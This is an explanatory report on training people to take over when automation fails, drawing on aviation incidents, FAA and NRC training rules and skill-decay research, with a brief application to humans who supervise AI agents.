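# Training people to take over when automation fails

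## What taking over from automation requires, and the training meant to preserve it

Automation does much of the routine work in airliners, nuclear plants, hospitals and large software services, and people stay on to step in when it fails. Takeover competence is the ability to notice that automation has failed, work out what is wrong and do its job safely in the time available. People who seldom do a job by hand tend to get worse at it, so these fields all run training meant to maintain takeover competence. People who supervise AI systems now face a similar problem.

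### A takeover near Perth

On 12 September 2015 an Airbus A320 was climbing out of Perth, Western Australia, in showery weather when its autothrust and autopilot disconnected at about 8,500 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Unreliable airspeed indication and stall warning involving an Airbus A320*, reconstructs the flight from its recorders and interviews with the crew.

An airliner calculates its airspeed from the difference between two pressures. A forward-facing tube called a pitot probe measures the pressure of the oncoming air, and ports on the fuselage measure the pressure of the still air outside. The A320 has three such systems, one for each pilot and one on standby. On this aircraft, water had collected in the probes because their drain holes were blocked. The flight computers had probably already rejected the standby reading during the take-off run, and when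 the remaining two disagreed with each other, the autopilot disconnected.

The captain took control at once and announced that he would fly ten degrees nose up. This matched the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but the ATSB thinks he was more likely reacting by instinct, putting the aircraft into a state he knew to be safe. The crew climbed to 20,000 feet, levelled out and began to troubleshoot.

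The alert that mattered, a message that the air-data systems disagreed, was missing from the screen at first because the screen holds seven lines and engine alerts had higher priority. The engine alerts had the same cause as the air-data message, since the engines check their own pressure readings against the aircraft's. By the time the crew worked down to the air-data message, the three airspeeds agreed again. Under the procedure, matching airspeeds meant that the fault lay in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, and that false stall warnings might follow. A stall is the loss of lift that occurs when this angle grows too large. The crew accepted this incorrect explanation.

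On the way back down, at about 10,000 feet, the captain's airspeed indicator began to read low. Both pilots noticed, compared the three indicators, switched the captain's display to the standby source and carried on. At 2,550 feet a stall warning sounded for six seconds. The captain said "disregard" several times and continued the turn. The warning was genuine, but it sounds before the aircraft stalls, and the aircraft had not stalled. The crew landed safely five minutes later.

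Taking over from automation involves at least four tasks: noticing the failure, flying manually, diagnosing the fault and deciding what to do. The pilots noticed the failure mostly because of the alarms, which made them immediately aware that the automation was gone, but they did not see the false airspeeds that had caused it. They flew well manually, and most of their decisions were sensible, including levelling off, turning back and declaring an urgency to air traffic control. However, they did not diagnose the fault correctly, and this led to a bad decision about stall warnings. The unreliable-airspeed procedure, which applied here, instructs pilots to respect stall warnings, but another procedure in the same manual tells them to expect false ones, which gives them a reason to ignore a warning. The pilots needed a correct diagnosis to know which procedure to follow.

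It would be unfair to blame only the pilots, because the ATSB found that the alert and its procedure could mislead any crew when a disagreement was brief. Airbus began changing both. How much diagnosis a person must do depends heavily on design. On another flight the ATSB examined, north of Darwin, the autopilot disconnected amid erratic airspeeds, but the display messages included AIRSPEED UNRELIABLE.

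### Bainbridge's argument

The standard account of why taking over from automation is hard comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She starts by arguing that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator the ones they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

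An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. The finer parts of this manual skill, such as judging how large an adjustment to make and when, fade without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may have become a novice again. Worse, when such a person takes over and the readings look odd, they will find it difficult to tell whether the plant is faulty or their last correction was clumsy.

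Knowledge also depends on practice. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practical exercises could substitute for this. She also reported a concern that early automated plants relied on skills their monitors had gained as manual operators, and that later monitors would not have that experience.

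Taking over also requires knowing the plant's present state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm has no time for this. Telling operators to watch more closely doesn't solve the problem, because studies of vigilance have found that people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a source on which very little happens.

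All this leaves operators less prepared for a task that is harder than the old one. They usually have to take over when something is wrong with the process, which calls for more skill and a lighter workload than average. Automation therefore increases the need for training while removing the cheapest form of it, daily practice on the job. Operators still get plenty of experience where alarms are frequent. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

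Bainbridge's five-page paper bases this argument on other people's studies. She did not measure how fast any skill decays, or whether manual control declines before or after diagnosis, and the practical importance of her argument depends on both. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her reasoning to people who supervise AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps of a task without step-by-step human instruction. They argue that overseeing an agent weakens the judgement and domain skill that overseeing requires. Theirs is a position paper and reports no experiment. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while the work is under way.

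### When no rule fits

"Diagnosis" can mean matching a pattern to a known fault or reasoning out an unknown one, and a training programme may build one ability without the other. The usual terms for this difference come from *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, a 1983 paper by Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. He distinguished three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly without conscious control, as in riding a bicycle. Rule-based behaviour applies a stored rule or procedure to a situation the person recognises; the rule may come from experience, instruction or a written checklist. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no known rule fits. The person has to state the goal, draw on a mental model of how the system works, think up possible plans and test them, either mentally or by trial and error.

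Knowledge-based reasoning means using an understanding of how the system works to decide what to do when no known rule fits. It is slower than following a rule, which is usually the efficient choice for everyday work. The skill, rule and knowledge levels interact in practice, and the line between the first two is blurred.

The hard part is shifting from one level to another. Rasmussen illustrated this with testimony to Congress from operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a reactor core partly melted in 1979. One operator said that the instruments indicated the accidents their designers had anticipated, and that he had interpreted a high reading on a level gauge based on an emergency procedure written for those accidents. Another said the crew kept looking for a procedure that covered their situation, but no one had written one.

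The Perth pilots did have a rule and followed it, but they could also have used knowledge-based reasoning. If water seals a pitot probe, the trapped pressure stays constant while the outside pressure changes with altitude, so the indicated speed reads too high in a climb and too low in a descent. The manufacturer's simulation showed this pattern on the captain's side, with errors of up to 60 knots in each direction. The low reading at 10,000 feet was a clue to anyone with this in mind, although it is easier to see at a desk than during an approach in poor weather.

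### Startle and surprise

Accident reports and training manuals often use "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably, but *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes them. Startle is a brief involuntary reaction to a sudden intense stimulus, such as a bang or a lurch. The reflex begins in the facial muscles about 14 milliseconds after the event. It disrupts simple movements for about 3 seconds and complex ones for up to 10, and can impair information processing for 30 to 60 seconds.

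Surprise is the reaction to finding that events do not fit one's understanding of the situation. The absence of something expected can cause it, even without a loud noise. It lasts longer when the gap between expectation and reality is larger, because the person needs more time to reassess. Startle and surprise can each occur alone. Someone warned of a loud noise may still jump, and a subtle failure of automation can baffle a pilot without making anyone flinch. When there is real danger, the two can contribute to acute stress, which makes reassessing the situation even harder.

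For training purposes, surprise looks like a larger problem than startle. Diarra and colleagues cite a count of incident reports filed in the United States between 1994 and 2013, in which 902 involved surprise and 134 involved startle. The ratio is only a rough guide because people use both words loosely, but the timing at Perth also suggests that surprise is the larger problem. The crew was still troubleshooting and still misunderstood the situation more than eleven minutes after the autopilot disconnected, long after any startle would have passed.

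### The four kinds of training

Upset-recovery training teaches pilots to recognise and recover from an upset, an unintended aircraft attitude or airspeed outside the range of normal flight. Pilots practise a fixed recovery procedure, which for a stall in the A320 was to pitch the nose down, level the wings and smoothly increase thrust. The training mainly preserves pilots' manual flying skills and their ability to recognise an upset quickly enough to start the recovery in time.

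Surprise-based scenarios confront trainees with events they do not expect. After accidents such as the loss of Air France 447 in 2009, aviation authorities called for training in startle and surprise. Annemarie Landman, whose simulator research is described in TU Delft's *Unpredictable training better prepares pilots for emergencies* (2019), argues that ordinary sessions are too predictable to provide it. Airlines have few scenarios and pilots tell each other what is in them, so a pilot arrives ready to carry out the engine-failure procedure, for example, and never has to recognise or analyse the problem. Varied, unpredictable sessions are meant to preserve pilots' ability to notice and diagnose problems.

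Required manual practice is the most direct response to the problem Bainbridge described. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator time where that was impossible. This practice protects manual control skills and, if she is right about how knowledge develops, some of the understanding needed for diagnosis. Mitchell and colleagues similarly propose that people who work with AI agents regularly do the underlying task without AI assistance.

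In fault drills and troubleshooting exercises, people have to find and deal with a planted fault, an error deliberately put into a system or a piece of work. In an unannounced drill, the organisers hide the timing, the content or both. These exercises target noticing, diagnosis and decisions, but their design matters. Bainbridge noted that simple pictures of a control panel can teach some faults, that faults that appear as changes over time need a dynamic simulator, and that practice in recognising known faults does not prepare people for unknown ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, which tests noticing more than diagnosis.

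### Rehearsed and novel failures

Any of these regimes can produce people who do well in the exercise. It is harder to know how far the benefit extends beyond it, and that may differ across three classes of failure.

A rehearsed failure is one the person has practised in much the same form. In October 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Japan to Australia lost its autopilot and autothrust, probably because ice crystals briefly blocked at least two pitot probes. According to the ATSB's *Unreliable airspeed indication 710 km south of Guam* (2011), the crew confirmed that attitude and thrust were normal, compared the three airspeeds, found that they agreed and re-engaged the autopilot 16 seconds after it disconnected. The first officer had practised unreliable airspeed when he qualified on the type, so for him this was a rehearsed failure. The captain could recall no such training but managed just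 as well, which is a reason not to give the training much credit. The captain's airspeed reading was wrong for only about five seconds, and the ATSB cautioned that a longer disagreement between the airspeeds could have been much more challenging.

A related novel failure is one the person has not practised but can solve with principles learned in training. For example, a pilot might have practised handling a lasting airspeed disagreement and learned how a blocked probe behaves. The Perth flight would still be new to that pilot, because the disagreement had vanished before anyone looked for it, but the pilot could find the answer from the physics of the probe. Solving such a failure is evidence of transfer, the effect of training on performance in situations that differ from those trained.

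Trained principles do not apply to an unrelated novel failure. In October 2008 another A330 suffered in-flight upsets near Learmonth, Western Australia, and the erroneous data concerned angle of attack, not airspeed. Knowing about blocked pitot probes would not have helped the crew explain the upsets. The operator of the aircraft in the 2009 incident said that it had added unreliable-airspeed training in response to Learmonth, although the ATSB stressed that the two events were of different types. Whether a failure counts as unrelated depends on the crew's training as much as on the fault, so one crew may have rehearsed a failure that is unrelated to anything another crew has practised.

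Good performance on a rehearsed failure is weak evidence of how someone will handle an unrelated one, because the two can draw on different abilities. A person can pass the rehearsed test with a rule-based response, recognising the pattern and applying the procedure learned for it, even with a poor grasp of the system. In an unrelated novel failure, the pattern is missing or misleading, so the person must notice that the rule does not fit and reason from how the system works. Heavy rehearsal could even do harm here if it makes a familiar procedure the first thing to come to mind. The Three Mile Island testimony is consistent with that, though testimony after an accident cannot establish it.

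Bainbridge pointed out that "Unknown faults cannot be simulated", so she proposed training general strategies with rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. Trainers can test this training in the same way, by leaving out some failures that its principles cover and some that they do not, then seeing how people cope with each kind.

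## What aviation and nuclear rules require operators to practise

Airline pilots and reactor operators must train to take over from automation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the rules for airlines, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets them for reactors. Both agencies issue binding regulations and non-binding guidance. The regulations mostly cover manoeuvres, shifts and tests, while nearly all the advice about handling surprise and everyday hand flying is in the guidance.

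### Upset recovery

In 2009 a DHC-8 turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, after its pilots made incorrect manual inputs during a stall recovery. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, lists the crash among the events that made the FAA pay more attention to manual flying. Congress made stall and upset training compulsory, and the FAA set out the details in 2013 in *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*. Airlines had until 12 March 2019 to comply.

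The central rule is 14 CFR 121.423, which appears as *Pilots: Extended Envelope Training* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations. At least once every 24 months, an airline pilot must practise:

- slow flight by hand
- flying by hand after losing reliable airspeed
- an instrument departure and arrival by hand
- recovery from upsets
- recovery from a full stall, and from the stick pusher if the aircraft has one (a device that pushes the control column forward near a stall).

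Pilots must practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months. All of this training takes place in a high-grade full flight simulator, although an airline that cannot get enough simulator time may ask to use another method for up to 12 months. As of July 2026, the rule was last amended in June 2024.

The Perth crew faced a loss of reliable airspeed. The rule names the manoeuvre but leaves the details to each airline's approved programme, so a pilot could satisfy it without ever practising an airspeed disagreement as brief as theirs.

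In *Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (Advisory Circular 120-111, 2015), the FAA advises airlines on how to teach these manoeuvres. It counts an aircraft as upset when it unintentionally pitches more than 25 degrees nose up or 10 degrees nose down, banks more than 45 degrees, or flies at the wrong speed for the conditions. Earlier courses mostly taught recovery from a fully developed upset. The FAA now wants pilots to spend more effort on noticing that the aircraft is leaving its intended path and correcting it early. Pilots start in the classroom, practise single manoeuvres in the simulator until they meet the standard, and then fly realistic scenarios. The FAA tells airlines not to grade upset recovery in proficiency checks.

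Other regulators have taken a similar approach. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked together in 2012 to agree on an approach, according to ICAO's manual on upset training (2019). ICAO (2018) also drafted a model circular with the same hand-flown manoeuvres and grade of simulator as the American rule. EASA's version includes a 2015 decision that Singapore's regulator lists as a reference in *AC 121-9-10(Rev 1)* (CAAS, 2022). According to Leonidov, upset training has been mandatory since 2019 in both recurrent training and type-rating courses, which qualify a pilot on a particular aircraft. Romania's regulator published further guidance, *Advanced Upset Prevention and Recovery Training* (AACR, 2026), in February 2026.

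### One stall recovery, step by step

The FAA's companion circular, *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (AC 120-109A, 2015), includes a sample exercise near the aircraft's maximum altitude. The autopilot is on, and the thin air leaves the engines little spare thrust. The instructor reduces thrust or distracts the crew with a minor malfunction while the speed falls. In one version, based on real events, the autopilot holds a fixed rate of climb as the airspeed falls, and the aircraft levels off at too low a speed to maintain that altitude.

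To stay level at a lower speed, the wing needs a larger angle of attack. When the stall warning sounds, the pilot should do the following:

1. Disconnect the autopilot and autothrust without letting the nose rise. If left on, they may make changes that a busy pilot does not notice.
2. Push the nose down until the warning stops. This reduces the angle of attack, which is essential to recovery.
3. Level the wings, so that the lift points the right way for recovery.
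4. Adjust thrust as needed. Full power can be a mistake, because engines mounted under the wings may force the nose back up when the speed is low.
5. Retract the speed brakes, panels that spoil lift and add drag.
6. Return gently to the intended flight path, since pulling up too hard can stall the aircraft again.

A pilot recovering from a stall at high altitude will probably lose several thousand feet. The FAA sets no limit on this loss and lists reluctance to give up height as a common error. Airlines used to teach pilots to apply maximum thrust at once and lose as little altitude as possible. The FAA has dropped that approach and warns that some pilots may have to unlearn it. This is an awkward precedent for any training regime, because pilots rehearsed, and examiners tested, a response that worked against the action that ends a stall.

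In another demonstration, pilots recover with the engines at idle, just by lowering the nose. This teaches them why the procedure works, which could help in a stall unlike the one they practised. For a full stall, the instructor has the pilot delay recovery after the warning to feel how the aircraft behaves. Most instructors report that pilots pull back against the stick pusher when they first encounter it, whatever they learned in class, so the FAA wants pilots to repeat the exercise until they stop resisting it. This fits Bainbridge's doubt about classroom teaching, though the evidence comes from instructors' observations, not a controlled comparison.

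Pilots practise full stalls and stick-pusher activations in training, but examiners test only recovery from an impending stall. They check that the pilot recognises it promptly, follows the procedure correctly and recovers within the aircraft's limits.

Stall training has a further gap for aircraft with envelope protection, software that normally keeps the pilot from stalling. Stalls in these aircraft typically follow a failure that has disabled the protection. The FAA wants pilots to understand such failures, but for manoeuvre practice it tells instructors to put the simulator into the degraded mode and clear all the warnings before the stall training starts. This is reasonable for teaching handling, but it means pilots don't practise diagnosing the failure in this exercise, which is the part of the task the Perth crew could not manage.

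### Surprise and the limits of simulators

Section 121.423 does not mention surprise, so stalls and upsets that every pilot expects can satisfy it. In its guidance, the FAA also asks that instructors not normally tell pilots that a scenario will involve an upset. Instructors should have many events to choose from, because pilots who know a short list will anticipate what is on it. The sessions should also carry no penalty, since pilots who could be penalised have a reason to warn their colleagues. Landman described such warnings in airline training.

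The FAA also tells airlines not to use surprise when checking stall recovery. This is reasonable, because a surprise check would be hard to keep secret and hard to make equal for everyone. But it means pilots are graded on stalls they expect, even though dangerous stalls usually come as a surprise.

Simulators are reliable only within the range of speeds and attitudes for which engineers have programmed and evaluated them. Outside that range, a simulator may respond to the controls differently from the real aircraft. Most also cannot reproduce sustained forces above or below normal gravity. In a real upset, pilots may feel much heavier or lighter, struggle to reach the rudder pedals and see loose objects flying about the flight deck.

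Practising in an unrealistic simulator can teach pilots habits that are wrong in the aircraft. The FAA calls this negative transfer and reports that it has happened when instructors did not know their simulator's limits. An instructor who wants to startle a crew therefore has to choose events within the simulator's validated range, which rules out some of the most violent ones. Simulator training also lacks the fear of a real emergency, because nobody expects to be hurt.

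Before the 2019 deadline, the FAA acknowledged that many simulators lacked the data to reproduce full stalls and upsets, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. Real stalls vary, but a simulator may produce the same stall each time, even with better data. The FAA suggested that future models might add random variation.

These limits matter more for handling than for diagnosis, because a simulator can reproduce an airspeed disagreement or a missing alert on its instruments without violent motion. Low fidelity is therefore a good reason to be careful with extreme manoeuvres, but a weak reason to leave out confusing instrument failures. The rules prescribe practice with surprise, but experiments are needed to test whether it carries over to new situations.

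### Hand flying between sessions

A simulator session every year or two leaves long gaps. Bainbridge suggested a little manual control in every shift, and regulators have encouraged something similar without requiring it. In 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert, SAFO 13002, encouraging airlines to include manual flight in training and ordinary operations. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, report that the agency cited an increase in manual handling errors and reasoned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. EASA published a similar bulletin in 2013. According to Leonidov, the FAA went further in a 2017 alert, recommending that airlines let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe and practical.

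The FAA suggests hand flying when workload is low and avoiding it where the airspace demands great precision. It also notes that pilots on flights with extra crew may get fewer chances to practise.

The binding rule on recent experience is much narrower. Under 14 CFR 121.439, as Gan and Gan summarise it, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type in the preceding 90 days. This ensures some recent experience of the two busiest parts of a flight. The rule does not set a minimum amount of hand flying in the climb, cruise or descent, where the autopilot does most of the flying and where it disconnected on the flights near Perth and Guam.

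In 2016 the Transportation Department's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, examined whether the encouragement had worked. The Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also kept up their manual flying, and that it was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. Gan and Gan see this as a case of a regulator asking for practice without measuring it.

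The stall and upset rule has since added hand-flown simulator exercises, but these do not show how much pilots fly by hand at work. Late in 2025, Leonidov still found no specific requirement to practise manual flying more often than at the annual proficiency check. He adds that checks on ordinary flights mostly assess procedures and teamwork, and that the manual part of a simulator check is usually brief. Airlines could probably track how much pilots fly by hand, because they already analyse recorded flight data for safety and the recordings can show when the autopilot was off. Without such tracking, it is hard to know whether the FAA's alerts changed anyone's habits, let alone whether the extra practice preserved pilots' ability to take over.

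### What reactor operators must do

The NRC sets a minimum amount of regular work. Its requirements are in 10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59. To keep an active licence at a power reactor, an operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour shifts (56 hours) or five 12-hour shifts (60 hours) in each calendar quarter.

Before an operator who falls short can return to the controls, the plant must certify that the person's qualifications are current and that he or she has worked at least 40 hours under the direction of a licensed operator, in the position the person will fill. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the required shift handover procedures. This gives the returning operator the feel for the plant's present state that Bainbridge thought necessary.

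Hours on shift are weaker evidence of skill at handling faults, because during steady operation an operator may spend much of a shift monitoring and rarely need to control anything manually. The NRC therefore also requires a continuous requalification programme, run in cycles of no more than two years. It includes lectures on the theory of operation, the plant's instruments and control systems, and its normal, abnormal and emergency procedures.

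The regulation then lists 27 kinds of control work and plant events, and operators must practise those that apply to their plant's design. Twelve come round every year. They include startup and shutdown, manual control of feedwater or steam generators, and losses of coolant, electrical power and feedwater. The other 15 come round every two years, among them:

- a control rod that is out of position or will not move
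- a break in a main steam line
- a failure of the instruments that monitor the nuclear reaction
- a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the rate of the reaction.

The last of these is a rehearsal of taking over from automation. Operators may use a simulator for anything they do not do at the plant, and senior operators get credit for directing the work. If a plant simulates an emergency on its real control panel, operators may talk through their actions without touching the controls, which can show whether they know what to do but not whether they can do it in time.

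American operators may not all practise exactly these 27 items. The NRC can let a plant replace the prescribed lectures, events and evaluations with a programme built through a "systems approach to training", which derives the training from an analysis of the job.

Every operator must also pass an operating test each year and, according to the NRC, a written examination every two years. The operating test covers a sample of the required tasks, and operators have to show that they understand the actions as well as perform them, so an examiner can ask about the reasoning behind a response. Supervisors or training staff also observe operators during real or simulated emergencies, and a poor evaluation leads to accelerated retraining. NRC inspectors may watch the training themselves.

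The two regulations last changed in December 2024. In February 2025 the NRC added an example about proficiency and an answer about requalification for new operators to the guidance in its *Operator Licensing Program Feedback*. It added an answer about annual operating tests that September. By May 2026, according to the unofficial copy at CustomsMobile, the code also contained Part 53, which has separate operating rules for commercial plants licensed under it.

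### First-look tests and evidence-based training

Fixed lists have an obvious weakness: people can prepare for them. Airlines have tried two ways of loosening the script.

The FAA's Advanced Qualification Program lets an airline design its own training in place of the standard programme. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2005) made this option permanent. The option replaces a set number of training hours with proficiency-based training and evaluation, which the airline derives from a detailed analysis of the job. Airlines must also send the FAA data every month, according to the agency's *Advanced Qualification Program (AQP)* page.

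Part of the programme is a "first look", which the Code of Federal Regulations (*14 CFR Ch. I*, 2024) defines as an assessment of certain flight tasks before the session includes any briefing, training or practice on them. It is meant to detect declining proficiency, partly due to the time since the last training. The first look is the closest thing in these rules to a routine measurement of skill decay. Because pilots get no reminder beforehand, it gives a better idea of what they have retained than an ordinary test after a briefing.

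According to an airline pilot's account in Plane & Pilot, instructors brief most manoeuvres at length in the classroom, except the first-look items, so pilots often know what is coming in the rest. The pilot's airline also changes each year's training in response to safety reports. For instance, if pilots have been making basic flying errors after automation failures, the next session may include a short visual circuit without the autopilot, autothrust or flight director (the display that guides a pilot's control inputs).

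A first look tests pilots without a reminder, but the tasks still come from a designated set, and a pilot may have practised all of them in earlier years. Good results are therefore evidence that pilots have kept their skill at handling failures they rehearsed. Updating the scenarios from safety reports has a similar limit, because it prepares pilots for problems that have already occurred.

Evidence-based training encourages airlines to base recurrent training on the needs and problems of their own operations. It is part of a wider move towards competence-based training, which tries to build general abilities because nobody can rehearse every possible failure. Fletcher (2017), in *Pilot training review*, surveyed the research for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and organised it around abilities such as situational awareness, problem solving and decision making, and workload management.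 Pilots with these abilities should cope better with an unfamiliar failure than pilots who have only memorised responses.

Fletcher reports that resilient skills help pilots adapt to many situations, but she found too few evaluations of whether training courses work. She also found no clearly defined, detailed framework of the knowledge, skills and attitudes to teach, and she did not know how widely airlines had adopted the newer methods. She searched the literature in 2015, so her review cannot show how well current programmes perform.

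"Problem solving" is also harder to grade than a stall recovery. Examiners need a problem that the pilot has not already learned to solve, and a way to tell good reasoning from a lucky guess.

### What the rules can measure

Regulators need requirements that an inspector can check, which helps explain why they count shifts, landings, dates and passes. Complete records show that a person has recently done certain work, and sometimes that they met a standard. Without such rules, an airline under cost pressure might never pay for a pilot to practise a full stall, and an operator who had been away for a year might go straight back to work in the control room.

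The records do not show whether the intervals are right. Neither 121.423 nor 55.59 ties its schedule to a measured rate of skill decay. Gan and Gan show how a requirement could use such a rate. Suppose people lose 10 percent of a capability in each period, and new training takes four periods to take effect. To stay at the required level until then, they must start at about 1.37 times that level (1/0.9³). These numbers are illustrative, and a real calculation would need decay rates for each skill. The FAA has commissioned work on the decay of pilots' cognitive skills, including a 2024 report by Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, *Cognitive Skill Degradation Phase III*.

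The larger gap is in diagnosing failures that the training programme does not cover. The American rules on aircraft upsets and reactors do not require a test on such a failure, so an operator with a perfect record could be excellent or poor at reasoning about one. Some of the required training may well help, since reactor operators study theory and pilots learn why lowering the nose ends a stall, but the official tests do not measure how much.

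Adding novel failures to the official tests would be difficult, for the same reason the FAA keeps surprise out of stall checks. A scenario is new only until the first people to face it tell their colleagues, and they have more reason to tell when a licence depends on the result. Regulators could instead run such tests without penalties, using the results to judge the training programme and the ordinary checks to decide each person's licence.

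## Laboratory experiments on forgetting and on learning to diagnose faults

Psychologists have studied in the laboratory how fast skills fade and whether training helps with faults it didn't cover, two questions that the American training rules leave open. They can keep volunteers away from a skill for months, or teach two groups differently and give both the same new fault, which an airline or a nuclear plant could hardly do with its own crews. However, the tasks are usually simplified, and the volunteers are often students.

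### How much people forget

In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 178 results from about fifty articles to produce a widely known estimate of skill decay. In a typical study, a group learned a task, took a test and took it again after some time without practice.

Arthur and colleagues expressed the change as an effect size, which is the average score on the later test minus the average score right after training, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary). An effect size of −1 means the average score fell by one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then does about as well as someone at the 16th percentile right after training.

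| Time without practice | Effect size | Results | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 0.02 | 3 | 45 |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 | 3,325 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 | 680 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 | 766 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 | 2,656 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 | 302 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 | 670 |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 | 3 | 275 |

The losses are large, but they do not grow steadily. People seem to lose less in one to three months than in a week, probably because each row combines different studies, with different tasks and amounts of training. Results also varied widely within a row. For gaps of one to seven days, the 95 percent interval ran from −2.53 to +0.51. Losses do tend to be larger after longer gaps, but nobody could use this table to predict how much a particular crew will have forgotten after nine months.

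The paper's abstract gives the loss after a year as an effect size of −1.4, but its table gives −1.27. Arthur and colleagues also say that people performed at less than 92 percent of their earlier level, which appears to confuse a percentile with a share of the skill. An effect size of −1.4 puts the average person below about 92 percent of the original scores, but the drop in performance could be small if those scores were close together.

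Operators who take over from automation need skill in both manual control and diagnosis, and people may forget the two at different rates. The average loss of skill was 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks, which need strength or coordination, and 1.15 on cognitive tasks, which need problem solving and decisions. If this holds for operators, they need to practise diagnosis more often than manual control, but the aviation rules mostly schedule practice of manoeuvres.

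Some of that difference may come from how researchers scored the tasks. The loss was about three times as large for accuracy (1.00) as for speed (0.32), and 95 of the 109 cognitive results were accuracy scores, compared with 50 of the 69 physical ones.

The setting of the test made the largest difference. People who returned to the same place and took the test in the same way lost 0.94 standard deviations on average, while those who faced some change lost 2.07. Only four results, covering 98 people, involved a change, so the size of this effect is very uncertain. The result is still worrying for emergency training, because real failures happen outside the training room.

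One common remedy for forgetting is overlearning, or continuing to practise after first getting the task right. Arthur and colleagues could conclude little about it because 148 of their 178 results had no information on it. They cite an earlier meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues that found a moderate benefit for retention.

### A larger analysis of practical skills

*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) collected 1,352 effect sizes from 457 sources. It covers only procedural skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube, and excludes tests of whether people could recite the steps or recognise them in a multiple-choice test.

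Tatel first repeated the 1998 analysis using older studies that met this narrower definition. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations within the first week, compared with 1.01 across all the skills in the earlier analysis. After more than a year it fell by 2.51, though only seven results covered such long gaps. The early difference may arise because people lose facts and reasoning sooner than practised movements, but it could also arise because the two analyses drew on different sets of studies.

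Tatel then estimated from the full collection that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without regular practice, and speed by 0.06. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), reports that people had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

These averages are better evidence than the 1998 table, but still weak for long gaps. Of the 493 gaps in Tatel's main analysis, 218 were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year. That leaves little direct evidence about the intervals that matter most to airlines, where a pilot may go two years between practice stalls.

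Another difficulty is that people relearn a skill while researchers are testing it. Someone given ten attempts may have a good average despite a terrible first one. An operator taking over from failed automation gets only one attempt, so researchers should score the first attempt separately. The FAA's first-look assessments, which come before any briefing or practice, already follow this principle.

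### How often to refresh a skill

At Tatel's rate, accuracy would fall by about a quarter of a standard deviation in three months and by nearly two standard deviations in two years. A two-year interval between sessions therefore looks long for a skill that people never use in between. In one study that Tatel cites, only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after they first qualified.

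These figures can't be applied directly to airline pilots or reactor operators, who have years of experience and do related work between sessions. Vlasblom, Pennings and colleagues (2020), in *Competence retention in safety-critical professions*, looked for evidence from jobs more like these. They started with 882 articles published since 2010 and kept 40, of which 39 were medical and one was about aviation. Of the 40, 23 had enough data to reconstruct how performance changed over time.

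Most of the studies found a decline in skill. Novices who did not practise after their first training lost the skill faster than novices who did, and faster than people with some experience. The quality of the initial training and the complexity of the task also mattered. Vlasblom and colleagues concluded that the best refresher interval was still unknown, especially for complex skills outside medicine.

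The research supports some general advice about spacing refresher training, but no single interval. New staff should have their first refresher early, probably within months, and rarely used skills should be refreshed more often than skills used every week. Diagnosis should have its own schedule, since it may not fade at the same rate as manual control.

An organisation can find its own refresher intervals by assigning people to different gaps, such as three, six and twelve months, and testing them before the refresher starts. According to ten Hove (2022), the Dutch Ministry of Defence started a three-year research programme on skill decay. The larger aim is to predict decay and adapt each person's training to it.

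A refresher can help without repeating the whole task. In two experiments on starting up a simulated plant, with 68 people in each, researchers compared several short refreshers. Practising or demonstrating the start-up helped people keep the skill, while rehearsing the steps symbolically or taking a test on them helped people keep the knowledge. An inexpensive exercise may therefore be enough to remind operators of the steps, leaving simulator time for carrying them out.

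*What should I do now?* describes two field studies in the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality, and they made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people took part in short game-like sessions on teamwork at work, and they used more of those skills afterwards. Both studies are small, but they suggest that short refreshers can work outside the laboratory.

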